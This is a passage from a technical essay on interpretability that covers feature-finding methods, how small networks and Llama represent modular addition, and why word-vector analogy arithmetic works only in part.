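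**Principal components** are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. In the example they are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, -0.89), which are "red plus loop" and "loop minus red" scaled to length 1. Neither is a feature. The method would do no better with the original perpendicular directions, because activations would then vary equally in every direction and any pair of perpendicular axes would qualify. It finds the right directions only if the features are perpendicular and differ in variance. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, and it passed through a solution based on principal components before reaching a better, nonlinear one.

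**Linear probes** minimize errors in predicting a label that the researcher supplies. In the example, they recover the exact readers from the first section, which are (0, 1) for red and (0.8, -0.6) for the loop when scaled to length 1. A probe's success is weak evidence of which features the network organizes its activations around, as Bernardi and colleagues' digit classifier showed.

**Sparse dictionary learning** finds a set of directions without using labels, usually more directions than there are neurons. It reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of as few of these directions as possible. A common version minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

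In January 2024, Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic described an early attempt to find feature directions in MNIST classifiers with one to three ReLU layers of 16 to 64 neurons. They had applied several dictionary methods, expecting an easier problem than language models. Many of the directions they found were interpretable. Each of these corresponded to one digit and raised the output probability of that digit. Several directions for the same digit represented different ways of drawing it. They found no directions for parts of digits, such as edges or loops.

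They could not tell whether these templates were the network's own features or just clusters of similar images. They had hoped that reconstruction error would fall steeply until the dictionary had the right number of features and then level off, but they found no such bend. Low error required either about as many directions as there were images or many active directions per image. They eventually moved on to language models, where they again found interpretable directions but no clear evidence that these were the models' own features.

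The penalty on coefficients is one reason to expect templates. The picture with red at 3 and the loop at 2 has the activation vector (3.8, 2.4). Building this vector from the two feature directions takes coefficients that sum to 5. A single dictionary direction pointing at (3.8, 2.4) needs a coefficient of only 4.49, the length of the vector. If this combination is common and the dictionary has room, "red loop" gets its own entry even though the layer's only features are red and loop. So even if a dictionary contains whole digits, the layer may still have directions for their parts, which are needed to add a loop to a digit.

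More recent evidence is also a reason for caution. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work in which sparse autoencoders, the most common dictionary method, scored nearly as well on several evaluations when their directions stayed close to their random starting values.

**Eigenvectors of the weights** require a different kind of network, but no activations. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two dot products, (w · x)(v · x), in place of applying an activation function to one. Without biases, any output of such a layer has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that one can compute from the weights. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v1, v2, ... of length 1 with eigenvalues λ1, λ2, ..., and the output is exactly

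λ1 (v1 · x)² + λ2 (v2 · x)² + ...

Keeping the terms with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation of Q for that number of terms.

In single-layer image classifiers, only a few eigenvalues per class were large, and a handful of the top eigenvectors preserved almost all of the accuracy. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. For clothing, the top eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Networks trained without added noise produced eigenvectors that responded mainly to stray pixels.

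Pearce and colleagues also studied a case with a known answer, training a network to detect whether an image resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The weights gave a single large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of that 1. One direction v covers both alternatives because v · x and -v · x have the same square.

The same square complicates latent arithmetic. Adding v1 to x changes the first term by λ1 (2 v1 · x + 1), which depends on x and is zero when v1 · x is -0.5. Eigenvectors for different digits also overlap, so to attack a classifier through one of them, Pearce and colleagues added a mask whose dot product was 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set. The eigenvector looked like a 3 but the mask did not, much as the exact reader for red differed from red's own direction.

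Eigenvectors needn't match the features a layer combines. If an output is the amount of red times the amount of loop, it can be written as a difference of two squares, ((red + loop)² - (red - loop)²)/4. In the two-neuron example, this output's eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, -0.89). Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model, in an output that becomes active when a negation such as "not" occurs with features that favour negative words. The output then makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The output's matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, -0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancelled. Adding a negation made the activations unequal, so the effects no longer cancelled.

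| Method | What it optimizes | Result in the example, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | variance along perpendicular directions | (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, -0.89) |
| Linear probes | accuracy on a given label | red (0, 1), loop (0.8, -0.6) |
| Sparse dictionary | reconstruction from few directions | (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0), perhaps also combinations |
| Eigenvectors, output red × loop | exact terms of one output | (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, -0.89) |
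| Eigenvectors, output red² | exact terms of one output | (0, 1) |

The first and fourth rows agree only because the example is symmetric. If red varied more than the loop, the principal components would turn towards red, but the eigenvectors would not change because the weights would be the same. The strokes in the bilinear classifiers are therefore hard to compare with the whole-digit templates in the ReLU classifiers. They come from different networks and different kinds of analysis, since a dictionary describes a layer's activations while the eigenvectors describe how one output depends on the layer's input.

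Latent arithmetic needs red's own direction, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the example. Of the candidates so far, only the sparse dictionary can find it, and only if most pictures contain just one feature. Subtracting the average activation vector of non-red pictures from that of red pictures also gives a multiple of it, however much the red and loop directions overlap, as long as loops are equally common in both groups.

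## Parallelograms and circles in networks that learn addition

A difference vector is useful for latent arithmetic only if it stays the same when the rest of the input changes. This is easy to check in networks that learn to add whole numbers, because each difference vector corresponds to a known step, such as from 1 to 2. Researchers can count how many of these vectors match and compare the count with the network's accuracy on sums left out of training.

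In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) gave each number from 0 to p - 1 a trainable vector, called its embedding. Their network adds the embeddings E(a) and E(b) and passes the sum to a decoder, a small multilayer perceptron trained to output the target for a + b. In one version the targets are fixed random vectors, so the targets for 6 and 8 give no information about the target for 7. Training adjusts the embeddings and the decoder together, using only some of the pairs (a, b). If a + b and b + a count as one pair, the numbers 0 to 9 give 55 pairs.

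### How one sum answers another

Suppose the training set contains 1 + 4 but not 2 + 3, and the embeddings satisfy

E(1) + E(4) = E(2) + E(3).

When E(1) + E(4) = E(2) + E(3), the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it gives the same output. If it has learned the correct output for 1 + 4, its output for 2 + 3 is also correct. Rearranging the equation gives E(4) - E(3) = E(2) - E(1). The step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, so the four embeddings form a parallelogram, as in an exact analogy.

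Training creates such parallelograms from pairs with equal sums. Suppose 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 are both in the training set, the decoder answers both correctly, and it never gives the same output for two different vectors. Then E(0) + E(4) must equal E(1) + E(3). If 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 are also in the training set, then E(1) + E(5) = E(2) + E(4), and adding the two equations gives E(0) + E(5) = E(2) + E(3). A network that also trains on 0 + 5 will therefore get 2 + 3 right. In an example from Liu and colleagues with the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 pairs (0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3) force all six embeddings onto a straight line with equal spacing, leaving only the starting point and the step free.

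Their representation quality index is the fraction of all parallelograms consistent with addition that the trained embeddings actually form, within a small tolerance. It is 1 for equally spaced embeddings on a line and almost certainly 0 for random ones. They predict accuracy from the same parallelograms:

predicted accuracy = (training pairs + unseen pairs that form a parallelogram with a training pair) / all pairs.

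The numbers 0 to 3 give ten pairs and three possible parallelograms, which match 0 + 2 with 1 + 1, 0 + 3 with 1 + 2, and 1 + 3 with 2 + 2. Suppose a network trains on every pair except 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2, and learns the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 5. Only the first parallelogram exists, so the index is 1/3. The predicted accuracy is 80 per cent, because it counts the seven training pairs and 1 + 1 as correct. Moving the last embedding from 5 to 3 would raise both the index and the predicted accuracy to 1. Fitting the training pairs perfectly doesn't require this change, because no two of them have the same sum.

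In networks that added the numbers 0 to 9 with one-dimensional embeddings, the predicted accuracy agreed well with the measured accuracy across training sets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues show this agreement in a plot but don't quantify it. Part of the agreement is automatic, because both accuracies include the training pairs, which a fully trained network gets right anyway. Liu and colleagues don't expect the match to carry over easily to embeddings with many dimensions. Such embeddings could form a perfect line in one dimension and be arbitrary in the others. The index would then be near 0, but the network could still generalize if its decoder ignored the other dimensions.

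The equations also predict how much data the network needs. For the numbers 0 to 9, the probability that a random training set forces the embeddings onto a line rises sharply when the set contains about 40 per cent of the pairs. The time real networks took to reach an index of 0.95 changed sharply at the same point. But enough data did not guarantee parallelograms. When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly, the network memorized the training pairs and failed on the rest. At learning speeds between those that led to memorization and those that led to prompt generalization, networks generalized long after they had fitted the training pairs, a delay researchers call grokking.

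This network adds the embeddings of its two inputs by design. Liu and colleagues point out that any rule that ignores the order of its two inputs can still take this form. Multiplication fits, for example, if each embedding represents a number's logarithm. But parallelograms give correct answers only if the rule assigns the same result to the pairs they match.

### Why exact parallelograms fail for modular addition

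Addition modulo p starts again at 0 after p - 1, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one o'clock. Distinct embeddings cannot form all the parallelograms this requires. Since 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and so on, the vector from each number's embedding to the next must always be the same. Taking p of these steps leads back to the first embedding, so p times this vector is zero. The vector itself must then be zero, which would make all the embeddings identical.

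The decoder therefore has to give the same answer for several different vector sums. A circle makes this manageable. Place each number a at

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. Then

E(a) + E(b) = 2 cos(w(a - b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum modulo p lie on one line through the origin. The difference a - b determines only each pair's distance from the origin and which side of it the pair is on. The decoder can read the answer from the line's angle unless the pair is too close to the origin.

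Liu and colleagues saw such a circle form in a transformer that learned addition modulo 53 with 256-dimensional embeddings. The first two principal components of the embeddings showed no structure when the network had fitted its training pairs but could not yet generalize, and showed a circle by the time it answered all unseen pairs correctly.

### Squaring a sum of two cosines

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives explicit weights for a network that solves modular addition. It has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The two numbers enter separately, so each neuron has one list of p weights for a and another for b. In the simplest case, these weights are cos wa and cos wb, and the neuron outputs

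(cos wa + cos wb)² = cos² wa + cos² wb + 2 cos wa cos wb.

Two standard identities, cos² x = (1 + cos 2x)/2 and 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x - y), turn this into

1 + ½ cos 2wa + ½ cos 2wb + cos w(a + b) + cos w(a - b).

The fourth term is the useful one. It depends only on a + b and doesn't change when a + b increases by p, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. The other four terms are by-products that the network has to remove.

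To remove them, Gromov shifts the waves by a different amount in each neuron. The incoming weights become cos(wa + φ1) and cos(wb + φ2), where φ1 and φ2 are called phases, and the useful term becomes cos(w(a + b) + φ1 + φ2). The network has one output for each candidate answer c, and the neuron's weight to that output is cos(wc + φ1 + φ2). Multiplying the useful term by this weight gives

½ cos w(a + b - c) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ1 + 2φ2).

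The phases cancel in the first part, which is largest when c is the correct answer. The second part and every product that comes from the by-products still contain φ1 + φ2, φ1 - φ2, 3φ1 + φ2, φ1 + 3φ2, 2φ1 or 2φ2. If many neurons have the same frequency and random phases, the terms that contain phases average out to almost nothing, while the first part adds up.

The phases don't have to be random. Suppose six neurons have φ1 = 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, and φ2 is four times φ1. The unwanted terms then contain 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 or 13 times φ1, apart from signs. None of these numbers is a multiple of six, so the phases of each unwanted term are spread evenly around a circle, and the term sums to exactly zero over the six neurons. Only 3 cos w(a + b - c) remains.

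A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones. With p = 59 and k = 1, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.994 for its neighbours. Adding the cosines for all 29 independent frequencies gives 29 for the correct answer and -0.5 for every other answer.

Gromov found approximately the same solution in trained networks. Their weights were periodic, and the output phase was close to φ1 + φ2 in most neurons, although some noise remained. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the solution with random phases, probably because training can tune the phases to cancel better.

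The same weights work with ReLU, though they need a wider layer. The |x|/2 part of a ReLU rises on both sides of zero, as a square does. Averaged over random phases, it produces the useful term with a coefficient of about 0.27 instead of 1. Gromov showed only by experiment that ReLU works, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the layer gets wider.

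### Clock and pizza

Gromov's weights for a and b have independent phases. If a network adds two embeddings from a shared table, as the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments does, every neuron treats a and b alike and φ1 equals φ2. The by-products that contain φ1 - φ2 then no longer cancel. Together with the useful term, they give

cos²(w(a - b)/2) × cos w(a + b - c).

The second factor still picks out the correct answer, but the first now scales the output by an amount that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the first factor is zero for numbers six hours apart. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both vector sums are at the origin, so no decoder can distinguish them.

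Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this pattern in ReLU networks, where the first factor is |cos(w(a - b)/2)| instead of its square. They call the method the pizza algorithm, because the decoder in effect checks which slice of the disc contains the midpoint of the two embeddings. Nanda and colleagues had already found a different method in transformers, now known as the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles by means of products such as

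cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb - sin wa sin wb,

and its output for candidate c is cos w(a + b - c), whatever the distance between a and b. The clock algorithm needs a way to multiply the two inputs. Attention provides one, because it scales the vectors from each position in the input by weights that themselves depend on the input.

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU perceptron. In both, the embeddings formed almost perfect circles, so the circles could not show which algorithm a network used. Other measurements could:

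| | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the embeddings follow cosine waves | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between the changes to E(a) and E(b) that would most increase an output. When a network just adds the embeddings, changing either one has the same effect, so the symmetry is close to 100 per cent. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing E(a) depends on E(b), and the symmetry is lower. Distance irrelevance measures how much the output for the correct answer varies among pairs with the same a - b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means a - b largely determines this output, as the pizza formula predicts.

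When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its individual outputs and the clock formula 75 per cent. With only its main circle, the network answered 33 per cent of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a - b. Using several frequencies solves most of this problem, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually closer together on another.

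As the proportion of ordinary to constant attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But many networks used neither method in its standard form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy, only 34 per cent had embeddings that met the strict criterion for circles, and with two to four layers the proportion was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, so circles are a common solution to modular addition but not a necessary one.

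### Which solutions small networks learn

The case for waves is strongest for wide networks with one hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), about networks with squared activations and at least 4(p - 1) hidden neurons. It covers those with the largest possible margin, which is the gap between the output for the correct answer and the highest other output for a fixed overall weight size. In these networks, each neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single frequencies and matching phases in trained networks, but those networks saw every possible pair during training, so the results can't show how well this solution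 generalizes.

A neuron's frequency depends on both the data and chance. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the network received each number as a version of one pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the waves one at a time, starting with the strongest. When each number switches on its own input instead, all frequencies are equally strong, and the initial weights determine which one a neuron learns. According to Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this as a competition in which frequencies tend to win if they start out strong and their phases nearly match. Memana also proves that a network with one hidden neuron need not settle on a single frequency, so training on this task doesn't always produce the single-frequency result.

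Researchers disagree about whether clock and pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Neurons with the same frequency respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals, much like the spacing of numbers that share a remainder, and several groups of these neurons together single out one answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also proposes that networks with and without attention compute the same map, from two circles to one, through different intermediate steps. The derivation above fits this view, because sharing the phases is enough to turn Gromov's solution into a version of pizza. The difference still matters for predicting a network's errors,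 because only a pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of its circles.

### How Llama adds months

Geometry predicts behaviour unusually well in these networks. Parallelograms indicate which unseen sums a network will get right, and the pizza formula indicates which pairs will be hard for it. But the task is addition, so vectors that combine by addition or rotation solve it directly. The results give little reason to expect the same of a picture classifier, which is not trained to add features such as "red" and "loop".

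Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, is a less artificial case because its training wasn't limited to arithmetic. Its vectors for the months form a circle, which can arise just from which words occur together in text. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding numbers rather than by moving halfway around this circle. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

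The calculation takes place in layer 18, at the last word of the prompt. Information about the answer is present immediately after this layer, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25. To test what layer 18 represents, they searched for small subspaces that carry the answer and copied their contents from one prompt to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and across all tests of this kind with months, the model was about as accurate as on ordinary questions. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. The layer also represented sums of 3 and 15 differently, although both stand for March.

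The numbers lie on several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. For example, 14 is in the same place as 4 on the circle with period 10, and all even numbers share one place on the circle with period 2. The circles with short periods seem to make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

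These two neurons belong to a group of 28, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that performs most of the layer's computation for addition. Switching off the group reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Each neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from the running vector. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, one quantity depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps for about 17 of the 28, so these neurons multiply one input by the other, as the clock algorithm does.

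Feucht and colleagues also edited the circles directly. They trained linear probes to find the circles in addition prompts, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted towards the new sum, although the probes had not been trained on such questions. However, the edits had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. Such large edits produce vectors far from any that the model normally computes, so they are weaker evidence than copying values from real prompts, which keeps them within the normal range.

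The study doesn't explain how the model gets from 14 to February, the step where it seems to fail most often. When asked for a month up to 12 months ahead, the model is right 82 per cent of the time, and most errors occur when the answer falls in the following year. When it answers incorrectly, copying its internal state into an addition prompt still reveals the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger set of questions with sums up to 96. The model correctly answered every question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 36 per cent of questions overall.

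## Word vectors, image generators and the first evidence for latent arithmetic

Vectors that add are obviously useful in a network trained on addition, but the results that made latent arithmetic famous come from networks trained on family relationships, words and faces, where the task involves no addition.

### A family tree in six neurons

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small perceptron on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each tree has 12 people, and both have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees yield 104 facts about 12 relationships, such as "father" and "aunt". The network took a person and a relationship as input, and Hinton trained it to turn on the output for every correct relative. Given Colin and "aunt", it should turn on two outputs, because Colin has two aunts.

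The network has one input for each person and one for each relationship. The 24 person inputs feed six neurons, and the 12 relationship inputs feed another six. Both groups of six feed a layer of 12 neurons, followed by a layer of six and then 24 outputs. Every neuron applies an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Only one person input is on at a time, so the first six neurons amount to a table with six learned numbers for each person.

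Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, with weight decay, and then examined the weights. One of the six person neurons mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate output for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The inputs contain none of this information, since they make every pair of people equally similar. Hinton's explanation is that such features let later layers express general rules. For example, if a person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer is also old.

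None of the six neurons encoded sex. Each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds no information, and one of the relationship neurons only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton suggests that the six neurons would have encoded sex if the task had included a relationship such as "spouse". A researcher trying to turn men into women in this layer would have been looking for a feature that the task gave the network no reason to learn.

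Most of the person neurons ignored nationality, so counterparts had similar activation vectors. The difference between Colin and his counterpart Alfonso should therefore be close to the difference between Charlotte and Sophia, as solving analogies by vector arithmetic requires. Hinton did not compute these differences. The evidence that the features were useful came from testing the network on four facts left out of training. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in a second run with different initial weights. The better-known account of the same network, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), mentions only the perfect score.

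With only eight test questions, seven correct answers don't establish a reliable success rate. But the network could not have produced these answers from direct associations between inputs and outputs, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer during training. In all four test cases that Hinton shows, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree, which suggests that the two trees shared features.

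### Word vectors without a hidden layer

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) gave each word a trainable vector and trained two simple models, skip-gram and CBOW, on large collections of text. Skip-gram uses a word's vector to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. CBOW averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it to predict the missing word.

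Earlier neural language models had a nonlinear hidden layer. Mikolov and colleagues removed it to save computation, so nothing bends a word's vector before the model compares it with possible outputs. They compared four kinds of model, each with 640-dimensional vectors and the same training text, on questions about facts (semantic) and about grammar (syntactic):

| Model | Semantic accuracy | Syntactic accuracy |
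|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network with a hidden layer | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The models without a hidden layer did best, although the four models also differ in other ways. For example, only CBOW and skip-gram use the words on both sides of a given word.

The "king" and "queen" example came from an earlier paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. The new test replaced single examples with 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses. For "big is to biggest as small is to what?", the program computes

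biggest - big + small

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. It ignores the three words in the question. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym is wrong. The best model, a skip-gram with 1,000 dimensions trained on six billion words of news, answered 65.6 per cent of the questions correctly. With a vocabulary of up to a million words, random guessing would score almost zero.

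### The nearest remaining word

Ignoring the question words can produce the right answer even when the arithmetic points in the wrong direction. Ignoring them looks harmless because no person would answer "small".

An example vocabulary has five words with two-dimensional vectors, and the question is "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?" The step from "banana" to "bananas" is (-1, 9) - (0, 10) = (-1, -1). Adding this step to the vector for "dog", (10, 0), gives (9, -1).

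| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity with (9, -1) | Allowed as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 0) | 0.99 | no |
| dogs | (10, 2) | 0.95 | yes |
| cat | (8, 6) | 0.73 | yes |
| banana | (0, 10) | -0.11 | no |
| bananas | (-1, 9) | -0.22 | no |

The program returns "dogs" and scores a point, even though the arithmetic increased the distance to "dogs" from 2 to 3.2. The correct step from "dog" to "dogs" is (0, 2), which has a cosine similarity of -0.71 with the step from "banana" to "bananas". The answer is right only because "dogs" is the nearest word to "dog" once "dog" itself is excluded.

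Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this matters, using Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions and three sets of skip-gram vectors. When the program could answer with any word, it returned the starting word ("dog" in the example) 93 per cent of the time and the second word of the example pair ("bananas") 5 per cent of the time. Without restrictions on the answer, the arithmetic was therefore right at most 2 per cent of the time.

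A short calculation shows what this implies about the difference vectors. Let the starting word b and the correct answer t have vectors of length 1, and let o be the step taken from the example pair. The correct answer beats the starting word only if

t · (b + o) > b · (b + o), or (t - b) · o > 1 - t · b.

The right-hand side is half the squared length of t - b, so if the two steps are equally long, their cosine similarity must exceed 0.5. This is the same limit below which adding a difference vector increases the error. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) uses this kind of breakdown and concludes that the steps in the usual test questions are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work.

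Linzen also built controls that leave out part of the calculation. One returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word without using the example pair. Another adds the starting word to the second word of the pair without subtracting the pair's first word, as in "bananas" plus "dog". The three sets of vectors differed in how many words on each side counted as context during training.

| Words of context on each side | Full arithmetic | Without the subtraction | Nearest neighbour only |
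|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

In the plurals category, with five words of context, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70 per cent of the time. Subtracting the step instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45 per cent of the time.

Another of Linzen's tests reversed each question, for example by asking for "scream" given "screaming". Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although exact parallelograms would work equally well in both directions. The full arithmetic tended to lose more accuracy in categories where the nearest-neighbour control also lost more (a correlation of 0.72). The largest drop, from 69 to 17 per cent, was for American cities and their states. The same exact step from every city to its state is impossible, because it would give all cities in California the same vector. The reversed question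 also has many reasonable answers, but the test accepts only one.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the vector offset method and two more accurate alternatives all depend on how similar the vectors are. They reject such regularities both as a model of how words are related and as a benchmark. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that both sets of researchers found that accuracy falls as the related words become less similar.

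In Linzen's comparison of the methods, the full arithmetic still beat every control that ignored part of the example pair, in every category, and its average lead over the nearest neighbour was 33 to 42 points. The example pair therefore does carry information about the relation. The vectors with two words of context ranked last on accuracy, the usual score, but had the largest lead, so they give the best evidence of consistent steps. These results support the claim that the difference vectors of a relation share a component, which is a much weaker claim than the exact parallelogram that the equation with "king" and "queen" suggests.

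### Where the shared component comes from

Word counts alone can produce additive structure. Let P(x | king) be the probability that a word near "king" is x. Suppose that making a person royal multiplies the probability of each neighbouring word x by some factor r(x), which is large for "throne", and that making the person female multiplies it by g(x), which is large for "her". If the factors act independently, then apart from constants that keep the probabilities adding up to 1,

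P(x | king) = r(x) P(x | man)

P(x | woman) = g(x) P(x | man)

P(x | queen) = r(x) g(x) P(x | man).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so

log P(x | king) - log P(x | man) + log P(x | woman) = log P(x | queen) + a constant.

In its basic form, skip-gram sets log P(x | word) equal to the dot product of the word's vector with a second vector for x, minus a constant that depends only on the word. If the model fits the probabilities exactly, the vector "king" minus "man" plus "woman" minus "queen" must have the same dot product with the second vector of every x. Unless all the second vectors lie in one flat slice of the space, such as a single line in a plane, only the zero vector satisfies this, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly.

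Real words violate the assumption that the factors are independent. For example, "queen" often occurs near "bee", and neither royalty nor sex explains this association, which adds an interaction vector.

Earlier explanations needed strong assumptions. Arora and colleagues (2016), for instance, assumed that word vectors are spread uniformly through the space. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) instead models each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, each of which contributes its own factor to how often two words occur together. It uses this model to explain why analogies appear even in the few strongest components of a table of word counts, why taking logarithms improves them, and why they persist when the text no longer contains the pairs that make up the relation.

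A small example shows how the first two effects arise. Let s and c be +1 or -1 for a word's royalty and sex, and s' and c' the same for a second word. Suppose words that agree on an attribute occur together 1.5 times as often as chance, and words that disagree half as often. The ratio to chance is then

(1 + ss'/2)(1 + cc'/2) = 1 + ss'/2 + cc'/2 + (sc)(s'c')/4.

The last term, an interaction, is half as strong as the terms for royalty and sex, so vectors with too few dimensions lose it first, and losing it improves the analogy. Taking the logarithm of the product removes it. The third effect also makes sense, because a word's vector depends on its counts with thousands of other words, and leaving out the cases where "king" appears next to "queen" changes very few of those counts.

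On this account, the parallelograms are a property of the text. They are already present in a table of counts before anyone trains a network, and a model without a hidden layer mostly preserves them. Word analogies therefore provide little evidence about whether a network with nonlinear layers would create additive features that its data lack.

### Averaging the examples

Mikolov and colleagues raised the accuracy of their best model by about 10 percentage points when they averaged the steps from ten example pairs instead of using the step from one.

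To see why this helps, suppose that all the difference vectors for a relation have length 1 and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of p. If we average n of them and apply the result to a new word, the miss as a fraction of the correct step is

√((1 - p)(1 + 1/n)).

| Cosine similarity p | 1 example | 3 examples | 10 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
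| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

A value above 1 means that the starting word is closer to the target than the result is. Adding the average brings the result closer only if p is above 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one example, 0.25 for three and about 0.09 for ten. Averaging over more examples can therefore move the result towards the target when a single example would move it away, though most of the distance remains even with unlimited examples.

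The remaining error is the new word's own deviation from the shared step, which can't be learned from other examples, however many there are. Average differences leave much unexplained in language models too. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that in one model's embeddings, the average difference between countries and capitals explained 18.58 per cent of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25 per cent for a random vector. Exact arithmetic would explain close to 100 per cent. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) got at most about 50 per cent accuracy on a similar relation using the unprocessed hidden vectors of Llama 2.

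Averaging also can't remove whatever usually accompanies the feature, such as the band members' surnames in the earlier "Beatles" example.

### Adding a smile to a face

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did the same kind of arithmetic with pictures. Their generator is a network that turns a list of 100 random numbers into an image. A second network tries to tell its images from photographs, and the generator learns to make this difficult. They took the input vectors behind some generated faces and computed

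smiling woman - neutral woman + neutral man.

The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. A similar sum using images of a man with glasses produced a woman with glasses. Adding and subtracting the pixels of the same images produced only blurred overlaps, because the faces were not aligned.

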